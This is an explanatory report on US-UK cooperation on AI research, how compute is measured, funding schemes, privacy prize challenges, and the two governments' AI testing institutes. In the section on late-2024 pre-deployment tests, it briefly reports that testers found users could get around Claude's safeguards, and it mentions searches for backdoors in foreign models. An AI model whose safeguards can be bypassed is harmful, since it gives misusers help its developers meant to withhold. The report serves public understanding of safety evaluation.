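# US-UK cooperation on AI research and how the two governments assess their computing capacity

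## Computing power for AI, how it is measured, and what governments can agree about it

The United States and the United Kingdom have cooperated on artificial intelligence through a series of written agreements since 2020, beginning with a declaration on joint research. In 2024 the two governments' new AI testing institutes became partners, and in 2025 the two countries signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which also covers the infrastructure that AI runs on. Over the same years each government has tried to work out how much computing power its country has and will need, and has spent public money on its own computers.

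People in the field call computing power "compute". Governments measure it in several units that are not easy to convert into one another. They also use "agreement" for documents with very different legal weight.

### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and using it means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a small number. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of these chips by late 2025. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. Buyers want more than it can supply, so a government that wants more compute has to compete with them for chips.

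AI chips are used for training and inference. To train a model, developers feed it data, measure its errors, adjust its numbers and repeat, often with thousands of chips running together for weeks. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT (2025), cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took between 10 and 100 megawatts of power, a wide range that reflects how little outsiders know about such runs. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Each answer takes little computing power, but requests arrive continuously. Ten tokens (fragments of words) a second is enough to give one user about 450 words a minute, and a popular service has to do this for millions of people. The consultancy McKinsey estimated for DSIT that inference made up 16% of British demand for AI compute in 2023, and expects it to make up 57–71% by 2035.

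Because of this split, borrowing an ally's supercomputer helps with some of a country's needs but does very little for others. Training tolerates delay, so a British team can train a model just as well on a machine in Texas. A voice assistant has to answer quickly, and DSIT argues that such services need data centres in the UK. It says the same of health and defence work, including training, because the data is sensitive.

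### Four units and how to convert them

The most direct measure of computing power is speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Large machines run at exaFLOP/s speeds, and one exaFLOP/s is a billion billion operations per second. Without "per second", the same abbreviation refers to a total number of operations, and official documents do not distinguish the two clearly. DSIT describes models above a threshold of "100,000 exaFLOPs", meaning 10²³ operations over a whole training run, but elsewhere uses "exaFLOPS" for the speed of a supercomputer.

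Counting chips is simpler, but chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

Researchers who apply for time on a shared machine usually request it in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. RETFound, a model that detects disease from eye scans, is an example of a modest project. According to DSIT, its developers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital used 8 to 16 Nvidia A100 chips for a month, which comes to between 5,800 and 11,500 GPU-hours. DSIT puts the electricity used at 2,300 to 4,600 kWh. That works out at 0.4 kW per chip, about the rating of an A100 alone, so the figure leaves out the power used by the rest of the server.

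The fourth unit is electrical power, which planners and investors prefer because a site's grid connection limits how much equipment anyone can install there. The usual measure is IT load, the power that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overheads.

Nvidia publishes enough detail to get from one unit to the next. The power table in NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* covers a standard installation of 127 servers with eight H100s each, or 1,016 chips. At peak the servers draw 1,295 kW, and the storage, management machines and network switches bring the total to 1,442 kW. NVIDIA rates the H100 itself at up to 700 watts, so about half the electricity goes to everything around the chip. The same specification implies a speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. From there:

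- 1,442 kW ÷ 1,016 chips ≈ 1.42 kW per chip
- 1 GW ÷ 1.42 kW ≈ 704,000 chips
- 704,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 700 exaFLOP/s
- 704,000 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 6.2 billion GPU-hours a year

A gigawatt of IT load runs about 700,000 H100s. This figure holds for H100s in one type of server at full power, and it would be different for another chip, server type or power level.

Even the overhead is a matter of judgement. In an older dataset, documented in *Estimation*, Epoch AI multiplied the chip's rated power by 1.82, which gives 1.27 kW per H100 and about 785,000 chips to the gigawatt. The error is larger when a developer announces a gigawatt without saying whether that includes cooling. Epoch AI assumes a whole facility's peak power is 1.4 times its IT load, so a gigawatt for the whole site would power only about 500,000 H100s.

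Leading chip designs do about 40% more computation per watt each year, according to Epoch AI, so a data centre's power alone does not determine its compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has more power than the Stargate site that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas (1,037 MW against 824 MW), but less compute, because the two hold different chips.

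Packaging also matters. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, uses 5,448 Nvidia "superchips", each of which joins an H100 to an energy-saving processor on a single board. Its designers had a power limit of 5 MW for the whole system, or 0.92 kW per superchip (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*).

| What the gigawatt supplies | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| H100 servers at Nvidia's peak figures, IT load only | 704,000 |
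| The same servers, with cooling and other overheads inside the gigawatt | 503,000 |
| Isambard-AI's design | 1,090,000 |
| Amazon's New Carlisle site, IT load | 789,000 |
| Oracle's Abilene site, IT load | 1,237,000 |

Precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, causes more trouble than any of this. Halving it roughly doubles the speed. An H100 can perform 67 trillion operations a second at 64-bit precision, which climate and physics simulations often need, about 990 trillion at 16-bit and 1,979 trillion at 8-bit. DSIT describes training as work for 16- or 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the data-centre database, assumes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit. Both could be right, since a university group with a small model has less reason to lower precision than a company spending billions.

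Nvidia's headline chip speeds assume sparsity, meaning that a model contains zeros in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip some of the arithmetic. Most users get no such benefit, so Epoch AI halves the published figures. British official figures do not appear to make that correction. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give Isambard-AI's speed as "over 21 ExaFLOP/s" at 8-bit precision, a total its 5,448 chips reach only at the doubled rate. Without sparsity the machine does about 10.8 exaFLOP/s at 8-bit and 5.4 at 16-bit, and its designers put it at a quarter of one exaFLOP/s at 64-bit. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) uses the measure behind the largest figure as a national unit, the "AI exaFLOP", which it explains as a quintillion calculations per second without mentioning precision. The unit is sound for comparing machines measured the same way, but comparing 21 AI exaFLOPS with the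 64-bit speeds in a ranking of scientific supercomputers would overstate Isambard-AI's relative speed by a factor of more than eighty.

These are all peak figures, and no machine runs at its peak all the time. Epoch AI estimates that data centres draw on average 60–80% of their maximum power, because of idle time and maintenance. Chips also compute more slowly than their peak speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A training run of 10²³ operations would take about 28,000 GPU-hours on H100s at full 16-bit speed, or 70,000 if the chips averaged 40% of that speed.

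Raw speed is an even poorer guide for inference. In a November 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Jason Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Memory and the links between chips explain much of the gap, and none of the four units measures them.

### Whose compute it is

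Public compute is computing power that the state pays for and that researchers, and sometimes small firms, can apply to use. Private compute belongs to companies, which use it themselves or rent it out. The balance has moved a long way towards the private side: *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025)

 records a growing share of total performance for companies and a shrinking one for governments and universities. Isambard-AI has 5,448 H100-class chips. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest private site Epoch AI knows of, has the equivalent of 1,475,000, about 270 times as many.

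Public and private computing capacity are not strictly separate. DSIT wants private partners to design, build and possibly operate some of Britain's future public machines, and it also plans to buy cloud capacity.

A country's compute can also mean the chips on its soil, the chips its companies own or the chips its people use. Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for these. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the compute that leading developers use, which differs widely from what they own. For example, the compute Anthropic uses at New Carlisle belongs to Amazon. The terms of such rentals are often secret.

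A data centre in the north of England owned by an American cloud company is British compute by location but American by ownership. British law applies to the building, and American law can apply to the parent company. Whether the data centre counts as "sovereign" depends on whether a government cares about where it is or who controls it, and DSIT has not settled on one test. It argues that sensitive applications need data centres in the UK, which is a test of location, but it also warns against relying too much on foreign infrastructure, which sounds more like a test of control.

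### What governments can sign

A treaty binds the states that join it under international law. The British government must normally lay a treaty before both Houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it, according to UK Parliament's procedural guide *Treaty*. The Foreign Secretary is responsible for concluding a treaty even when another department negotiated it, according to FCDO's *UK Treaties*. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents also make binding executive agreements without that vote.

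A memorandum of understanding, or MOU, avoids nearly all of this. It creates political commitments, not legal ones. It can still include promises of money, and the British government does not have to tell Parliament that it exists. An MOU differs from a treaty in what the signatories intended, which the wording usually shows. Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer who advises the Foreign Office, explains that states "agree" in the "articles" of a treaty, but "decide" or "accept" in the "paragraphs" of a non-binding text. The Technology Prosperity Deal is an MOU, despite its name. Departments carry out an MOU from budgets that Congress or Parliament has approved, and if the money does not come, the other side cannot go to court.

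A joint funding call is smaller in scope, but its funding is more firmly committed. Research funders in the two countries together invite applications from teams with scientists from both countries, and each funder normally pays the researchers in its own country. The legal obligations are in the grants between funders and universities, and neither government is obliged to the other to repeat the call.

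Agencies can also arrange directly with each other to exchange staff, test the same model or share data. These arrangements are usually non-binding too. They can begin within weeks because each agency uses its own employees and covers its own costs. They can also lapse without any announcement after either agency gets a new director or a smaller budget.

### Who does the work

On the American side, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), part of the White House, advises the president and coordinates science policy across the government. It often represents the United States in agreements of this kind, but it has little research money. The Energy Department has more, and it owns the national laboratories and their supercomputers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research and leads the programme that gives American academics access to AI compute. The Commerce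 Department controls exports of AI chips and includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

Britain had a simpler arrangement until July 2026, when a new government broke up DSIT. The department, founded in 2023, was responsible for AI policy, public compute and the AI Security Institute, which tests models. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, paid for science and shared the cost of some supercomputers. The UK government's fact sheet on the reform, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns science and innovation to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. American officials who dealt with one department on both research and model testing now deal with two. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, holds a joint post in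 both, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*.

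## The 2020 declaration on AI research and how joint research is paid for

On 25 September 2020 the United States and Britain signed a declaration of about 500 words on cooperation in AI research. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, signed for the United States. Oliver Dowden, the digital and culture secretary, and Alok Sharma, the business secretary, signed for Britain, where separate departments still handled digital policy and science. The signing was part of a two-day economic meeting between the governments, which also covered investment screening, supply chains and telecoms security. The White House (2020) called the declaration a "historic agreement".

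### What the two governments signed

The full text, the UK government's *Declaration of the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2020), opens with seven paragraphs on why AI matters for growth, health, democratic values and security. The governments then list four things that they intend to do:

- take stock of the scientific cooperation they already have, and use it for AI
- recommend priorities for future work, particularly where both countries have a strong interest and each has something different to offer
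- coordinate their plans and programmes in those areas "as appropriate", including work with companies and collaboration between researchers and students
- promote research on difficult technical problems in AI, and guard against the use of AI for authoritarianism and repression

They also intended to set up a government-to-government dialogue on these subjects.

The declaration includes no funding figure or deadline, assigns no office to carry it out, and does not specify who would attend the dialogue or how often it would meet. It also doesn't mention compute, although the preamble covers public datasets, regulation, apprenticeships and computer science teaching. The governments used "intend" where a treaty would use "shall", which fits Hill's description of a non-binding text.

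### The agreements it relied on

A channel for funding joint research already existed, so the 2020 declaration did not need to create one. It refers to a 2017 science and technology agreement and to a memorandum between the two countries' main research funders, NSF and UKRI.

The 2017 agreement has much more legal force than the 2020 declaration. Its text, in the State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2017), has numbered articles and uses "shall" throughout. It took effect the day it was signed, 20 September 2017, without time for a Senate vote, so in US terms it is an executive agreement, although the UK government called it a treaty. American science agencies had asked for the agreement, partly to make very large projects easier to start, according to Henry (2017), in *US and UK Sign First-Ever Umbrella S&T Agreement*. The first such project was a neutrino experiment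 at Fermilab, near Chicago, to which Britain pledged £65 million. The White House science office was already listing AI among the agreement's intended subjects in 2017.

The agreement mostly sets default rules, so that officials do not have to negotiate them for each project. If a British and an American scientist invent something together under the agreement, the two governments own it jointly, and each may exploit it in its own country. Rights in other countries depend on what each side contributed. Both governments must try to ease the entry of visiting scientists and their equipment, but national law takes precedence, including export controls such as the American ones on AI chips.

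The agreement provides no money. Article III leaves funding to separate "implementing arrangements", and Article IX says the agreement does not affect arrangements that the two countries' agencies make independently. The research funders could therefore keep working together under their own memorandum if either government ended the agreement, which takes 90 days' notice. Unless this happens, the agreement renews automatically every ten years, first in September 2027.

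The funders' memorandum dates from 2013, when NSF signed the first version with RCUK, the umbrella body for Britain's research councils that UKRI later replaced. That version was to run until 2018, and the funders renewed the memorandum that year and again in 2023. Its "lead agency" arrangement allows a team with members in both countries to send one proposal to one of the funders.

### How a joint project gets its money

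Under a lead agency arrangement, one funder organises the review for both, and each still pays for its own side of the project. Without one, a transatlantic team has to apply to both funders, which run separate reviews on their own timetables, and a rejection by either can stop the whole project.

Suppose a group in Pittsburgh and a group in Edinburgh want to develop a way to test medical AI systems, and Pittsburgh will do most of the work. The American funder would be NSF, and the British funder would be the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds most computer science. NSF describes the procedure in a letter to researchers, and UKRI's *EPSRC-NSF Lead Agency Opportunity* (2023) describes the British side.

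The team first picks a lead agency, here NSF, based on where most of the research will take place. At least three months before applying, the team sends NSF an expression of interest with a summary of up to 5,000 characters, a breakdown of what each country's researchers will do, and an estimate of each side's costs. NSF passes this to EPSRC. Both agencies check that the project falls within their remit and that the universities are eligible, and NSF aims to reply within 30 days.

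The team then has three months to submit the full proposal, and its budget should stay within 10% of the estimate. If Edinburgh's estimate was £300,000, it can ask for between £270,000 and £330,000. The Edinburgh costs go in an attachment because NSF's budget form is only for American expenses. EPSRC pays 80% of the full cost of the British research, so it would contribute £300,000 to work costing £375,000.

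NSF's reviewers judge the proposal alongside all the ordinary proposals in the same round, with no separate competition for transatlantic projects. Neither funder reserves money for AI under the scheme, so the Pittsburgh and Edinburgh team could easily lose to an entirely American team working on something else.

If NSF decides to fund the project, it shares the reviews with EPSRC, which makes its own decision in light of NSF's. Edinburgh then submits its part of the proposal to EPSRC, which does not send it for a second peer review. Both funders need to have money available, and because their financial years differ, one group may have to wait for the other before starting. Each group receives a separate grant under its own funder's rules, and neither funder pays for research in the other country.

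By January 2023 the funders had made 233 awards this way, worth £185 million in total, according to an impact assessment by the consultancy Perspective Economics for UKRI (2023). The two countries' shares were almost equal, with the UK paying £92 million and the US $122 million. The average project received about £800,000, enough for a few researchers on each side for several years but far too little to train a large AI model. The number of new projects grew from four in 2010, when the funders still arranged them case by case, to 55 in 2022.

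UKRI's *UK-US research partnership is a match made in heaven*, an article by its North American office, adds that these joint applications tend to score higher in British peer review than applications with no foreign partner. This may be because international teams do better work, or because only strong teams take the trouble to find a foreign partner. None of the funded projects the article gives as examples is about AI; they cover fossil fungi, medicine manufacturing and the wind turbine supply chain.

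One reason is that computer scientists could not use the scheme until late. UKRI's *EPSRC-NSF (ENG) Lead Agency Agreement* (2022) covered three divisions of NSF's engineering directorate. The funders extended the scheme to NSF's computer science directorate only in June 2023, nearly three years after the declaration. That directorate includes the division of Information and Intelligent Systems, the most obvious place to send an AI proposal. Before the extension, an AI team could use the scheme only if its project also counted as, say, engineering or social science.

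In February 2026 the scheme was still open, but UKRI's *International agreements* page warned applicants that either funder might take longer than usual to process applications, and referred them to NSF's guidance on recent executive orders.

### A workshop, and its request for shared compute

The award with the clearest link to the declaration is an ordinary conference grant, outside the lead-agency scheme, that NSF gave in March 2022 to Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University. The grant was for the logistics of an online workshop for about 20 researchers from each country, which EPSRC co-sponsored. The workshop's aim was to choose priorities for joint research, according to Columbia University's *US-UK Workshop on Developing a Roadmap for Collaborative AI R&D*.

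More than 40 people attended the workshop on 3 and 4 May 2022, for four hours each day. *Findings and Recommendations of the May 2022 US-UK AI Workshop* (Wing and Wooldridge, 2022) states that the funders held it "in furtherance of this declaration". The governments had said nineteen months earlier that they would recommend priorities, and the workshop did so.

Wing and Wooldridge acknowledge that there was no "Eureka!" moment, and the research topics were fairly predictable. They recommend work on AI systems that people can trust and whose decisions people can understand, better tests of what models can do, and models that need less data. At the start of the century, they write, a PhD student could do leading AI research on a desktop computer. By 2022 some models cost millions of dollars to train, and participants complained that companies were "hollowing out" university departments because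 academics took joint posts in industry to get access to computing power.

One discussion question was what the AI equivalent of the Large Hadron Collider would be, and whether governments should build one or two. Wing and Wooldridge asked NSF and EPSRC to support something smaller, a computing resource shared by the two countries that would build on Britain's Turing Institute and Hartree Centre and on the planned US National AI Research Resource. They thought it unrealistic for governments to match the billions that companies were spending. Academics would use the shared resource alongside cloud credits and their own universities' clusters.

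They put this in their most urgent category, which was for things the two funders could pay for within two years. Training runs could be done remotely. But the recommendation was not binding, and the two funders had no joint budget to buy a computer with. They also suggested cheaper measures, such as exchange visits for PhD students and research on models that cost thousands of dollars to build instead of millions.

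### The privacy prizes

The clearest joint product in these years was a pair of competitions on privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods of analysing data without revealing the sensitive information in it. The two governments announced the competitions in December 2021 at the Summit for Democracy, an international meeting that President Biden convened, and opened them in July 2022 with a combined prize pool of $1.6 million (£1.3 million).

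All entrants had to use federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays in several places. For example, five banks might want a model that spots money laundering but be unable to share customer records. A coordinator sends every bank the same starting model. Each bank trains its copy on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers. The coordinator averages these changes, sends out the updated model and repeats the process.

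This keeps the records inside the banks, but the changes depend on those records, so an attacker who studies the changes can sometimes work out what was in the data. The entrants therefore had to combine federated learning with other protections. Encryption, for example, can let the coordinator see only the total of all the banks' changes, and random noise can hide the effect of any one customer.

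Teams could enter either or both of two tasks. The financial crime task was to detect suspicious payments, using artificial data that the payments network Swift had made with BNY Mellon, Deutsche Bank and the data company MOSTLY AI. The pandemic task was to predict each person's risk of infection, using health and travel data that the University of Virginia supplied about an artificial population.

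UKRI's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenges winners* describes the competitions' three phases. In the first, each team wrote a paper on its proposed method. Judges picked 12 winners from 76 entries and awarded them $157,000, according to NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*. In the second, teams wrote the software and submitted it to DrivenData, a data science contest company whose platform trained and tested the models. In the third, independent "red teams" attacked the entries and tried to recover the original training data. A panel of experts chose the winners using the results of these attacks and its own assessment.

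The governments announced the results at the second Summit for Democracy on 30 March 2023. The American judges gave separate prizes for each task, and the British judges ranked all their finalists together.

| Competition | Financial crime | Pandemic forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1. Scarlet Pets (Rutgers); 2. PPML Huskies (Washington Tacoma, Delft, Brasilia); 3. ILLIDAN Lab (Michigan State, Calgary) | 1. puffle (Carnegie Mellon); 2. MusCAT (Broad Institute, MIT, Harvard Business School, Texas, Toronto); 3. ZS_RDE_AI (ZS Associates) |
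| United Kingdom | Joint 1. University of Cambridge; joint 1. STARLIT (Privitar, University College London, Cardiff); 4. Featurespace | 3. Faculty |

Among the red teams, Trūata, a privacy company, won the British prize, and a team from ETH Zurich came first in the American competition. Privitar, one of the partners in STARLIT, won a further prize for a design that used private set intersection, which lets two organisations find the records they have in common without showing each other the rest.

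None of the ten teams in the table combined a British institution with an American one, although several had members in Canada, the Netherlands or Brazil. The governments designed the competitions together but ran and paid for them separately. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, and Innovate UK, which funds business research, ran the British one. NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology paid for the American one. The governments divided the work as in the lead-agency scheme, except that the researchers did not have to work together.

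The prizes are also weaker evidence about privacy than the announcement suggests. An entry that survived the attacks had withstood only a few red teams working for a limited time, and a better attacker might still break it. The artificial data let strangers attack the systems without endangering anyone's records, but the results don't show how well the models would work on a real bank's payments. Still, few government AI competitions include an adversarial test, and this one included one from the start. The UK government's *At Summit for Democracy, the United Kingdom and the United States Announce* also promised a demonstration day in London that May. The artificial pandemic dataset remained available to other researchers, according to DrivenData's *U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*.

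### From research to safety

Ten weeks after the prizes, on 8 June 2023, President Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, issued the Atlantic Declaration, a much longer statement on economic cooperation. The White House's *The Atlantic Declaration* (2023) lists AI as one of five priority technologies but is more specific about the other four. The governments planned to pursue basic research questions in quantum science, run joint research projects in telecoms, agree a joint workplan for synthetic biology, and begin exploring joint semiconductor research within twelve months. The declaration has one sentence on AI, about accelerating cooperation "with a focus on ensuring the safe and responsible development of the technology".

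A later passage gives details, mainly about support for the AI safety summit that Sunak was planning for that autumn. The governments also promised a new collaboration on privacy-enhancing technologies, continuing the subject of the prizes. They placed all the technology work under existing frameworks and named two, the 2017 science agreement and a Comprehensive Dialogue on Technology and Data, but did not name the 2020 declaration on AI research.

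Officials reviewed progress at the White House in May 2024. The UK government's *Atlantic Declaration Action Plan* lists achievements including an arrangement for transferring personal data between the countries and the memorandum on AI safety that the two governments signed that spring. None of the listed achievements is a joint AI research programme.

The Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology met in Washington on 14 March 2024 and wrote to both leaders the same day. In the UK government's *Joint Statement to leaders from the United Kingdom's Prime Minister's Council* (2024), they observe that private investment was driving most AI development. They ask the governments to consider carefully the "appropriate scale and focus" of public investment in AI research but do not suggest a scale, leaving the question as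 a possible subject for the two countries' national academies. They also "strongly support" closer coordination of research funding and better access to data.

The academies soon had a chance to discuss it at a two-day US-UK scientific forum in June 2024. The Royal Society's *Science in the age of AI* (2024) is the forum's programme. The councils had referred to "ongoing collaboration" between the academies, so the forum was probably already being prepared when they wrote.

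### What the declaration changed

Only the May 2022 workshop follows directly from the declaration, because its organisers gave the declaration as their reason for holding it.

The evidence that the declaration brought computer science into the lead-agency scheme is weaker. UKRI's impact assessment traces the talks that led to the change to the declaration and a similar 2021 statement on quantum technology, and UKRI presented the wider scheme as a way to support both AI and quantum research. This is plausible, since officials at a funding agency can cite a declaration when they ask colleagues for a change. But UKRI commissioned the assessment to celebrate its own North American office, which had led those talks. The funders had also been adding disciplines since 2013, and by 2023 the scheme covered nearly every field that both of them supported. Computer science would very likely have joined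 anyway, perhaps a year or two later.

The figure of 233 awards does not measure how much AI research came out of that change, because it stops in January 2023, five months before computer scientists could apply. The title of every proposal under the new scheme must include the name of the NSF directorate and "EPSRC", so it should be possible to count the AI projects in the funders' grant databases.

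The declaration probably played little part in creating the privacy prizes. The prizes did suit its aims of sharing good practice on public datasets and preventing AI from being used for repression, and the White House science office and NSF were natural partners for both the declaration and the prizes. But when the British government announced the winners, it traced the competitions to the Summit for Democracy and did not mention the declaration. The summit was the project of a new American president, who took office after the declaration.

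Everything else was in place before the declaration of September 2020. The funders had renewed their memorandum in 2018 and were due to renew it again in 2023. The 2017 agreement already covered AI. Scientists were also bringing AI into joint projects without special encouragement. For example, the funders set up a British-American study of the Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica because of sea levels, and the study, under way since 2018, produced a machine learning method for measuring how fast the ice moves. Papers that acknowledge money from both NSF and British research councils increased more than thirtyfold between 2013 and 2018, though this count includes papers by researchers who held separate grants.

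It is harder to judge whether the governments kept their 2020 promise of a dialogue. By 2023 they had a Comprehensive Dialogue on Technology and Data, but it covers far more than AI research, and the Atlantic Declaration does not connect it with the 2020 promise.

British spending suggests that AI was a low priority. In 2018 the British government set up the Fund for International Collaboration for joint programmes with other countries, and by 2022 the fund had awarded £61.9 million to work with American and Canadian partners. Data science, AI and quantum technology together received £5.2 million of that, about 8%, while earth and climate science received £23.1 million. When the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in 2025, they still listed joint research programmes between NSF, UKRI and other science agencies among the things they intended to establish, according to the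 White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and Britain.

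## The partnership between the two governments' AI testing institutes

Joint testing of AI models got further than joint research, mainly because each government had its own staff to do it and didn't have to wait for grants. Both governments announced AI Safety Institutes in November 2023, around the summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park. The British institute was part of DSIT, and the American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June and has since been renamed again.

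### The memorandum of April 2024

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. It took effect immediately, according to the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024). The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises what the institutes intended to do:

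- develop a shared approach to testing models, including methods, infrastructure and procedures
- carry out at least one joint test of a model that the public could already use
- do technical research on AI safety together
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across all their work, within national laws and their contracts

The governments also planned to form similar partnerships with other countries and to work on international standards for testing. Donelan told Parliament about the memorandum two weeks later (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024).

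Most of the memorandum's commitments are vague. The joint test is the only one that an outsider could confirm had been carried out, and the institutes promised only to "explore" swapping staff. The mention of contracts is important because a company that lends an unreleased model to one institute does so under an agreement that can forbid the institute to pass anything on. The memorandum therefore gave neither institute a right to see a model that the other had.

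In October and November 2024, the institutes kept their promise of a public test by testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with Singapore's institute. They used three standard question sets, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and knowledge in fourteen languages. NIST acknowledges in its account that some of these were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model. The institutes wanted to learn how three teams could run the same test, and their specialists met weekly to compare notes.

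### How a joint test runs

The institutes' better-known tests that autumn went beyond the memorandum because they covered models the public could not yet use, so the institutes needed the developers' consent. AISI had already tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, according to Anthropic's Jack Clark in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that summer and planned to give them feedback together with its British partner, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

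The institutes first jointly tested an unreleased model when they evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff had access to the model for a limited period. They first tried it on a small set of practice tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in the test that might have limited its performance. They then corrected the prompts and software, ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

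The American and British institutes each ran their own tests on hacking skills, on software and AI development, and on the model's safeguards, and they discussed methods and results as they went. Only the American institute published findings on biology. Running separate tests takes more work than splitting the subjects, but a flaw in one institute's tests is less likely to mislead both.

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent. The testing software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with some reasoning and a proposed command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back. This cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. Other tests were multiple-choice questions, or sessions in which a scientist watched the model work.

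The public learned the results only after each release, four weeks later for Claude and 13 days for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's safety report on o1 mentions the institutes' tests but not the results. The institutes also stated that their findings were not a judgement on whether a model was safe to release, and they had no power to delay a release.

### What the tests of late 2024 found

The institutes compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its previous version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Claude. The scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

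| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" level cybersecurity tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine learning model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

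Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. In the American cybersecurity test, Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. With so few tasks, a score of about a third has a standard error of roughly seven percentage points. The result for o1 is firmer, because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

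The last column shows a bigger problem. The four models compared with o1 are the same four as in the Claude test, so the best score among them should have stayed about the same. It did in software engineering and in the American cybersecurity test. But within a month it rose from 36% to 46% in the British cybersecurity test and from 47% to 58% in general reasoning, and fell from 57% to 49% in the machine learning test. Changes in the testing were probably responsible, since the models had hardly changed. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools, and they redesigned their agents to help it recover from errors. Treating the scores as fixed properties of the models would therefore introduce an error of as much as 11 points, which is larger than most of the differences in the table.

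In biology, the American institute used questions about practical laboratory research. Claude did worse than human experts on most of them, but it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software. Both institutes also found that users could get around Claude's safeguards, as other researchers had found with other models. The o1 report does not cover safeguards.

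### New names and new remits

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on risks such as cyber-attacks, weapons and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In practice, AISI has kept a broad research programme, including large experiments on how AI models persuade people.

The American change was more political. MeriTalk reported that Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced it on 3 June 2025 and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He also promised that the centre would keep evaluating commercial systems. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name.

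The American centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates risks from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Its duties towards other countries have changed more. It now compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors in foreign models. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

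The centre had taken that long title, its third name, by October 2026. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

### Joint and parallel work since the renamings

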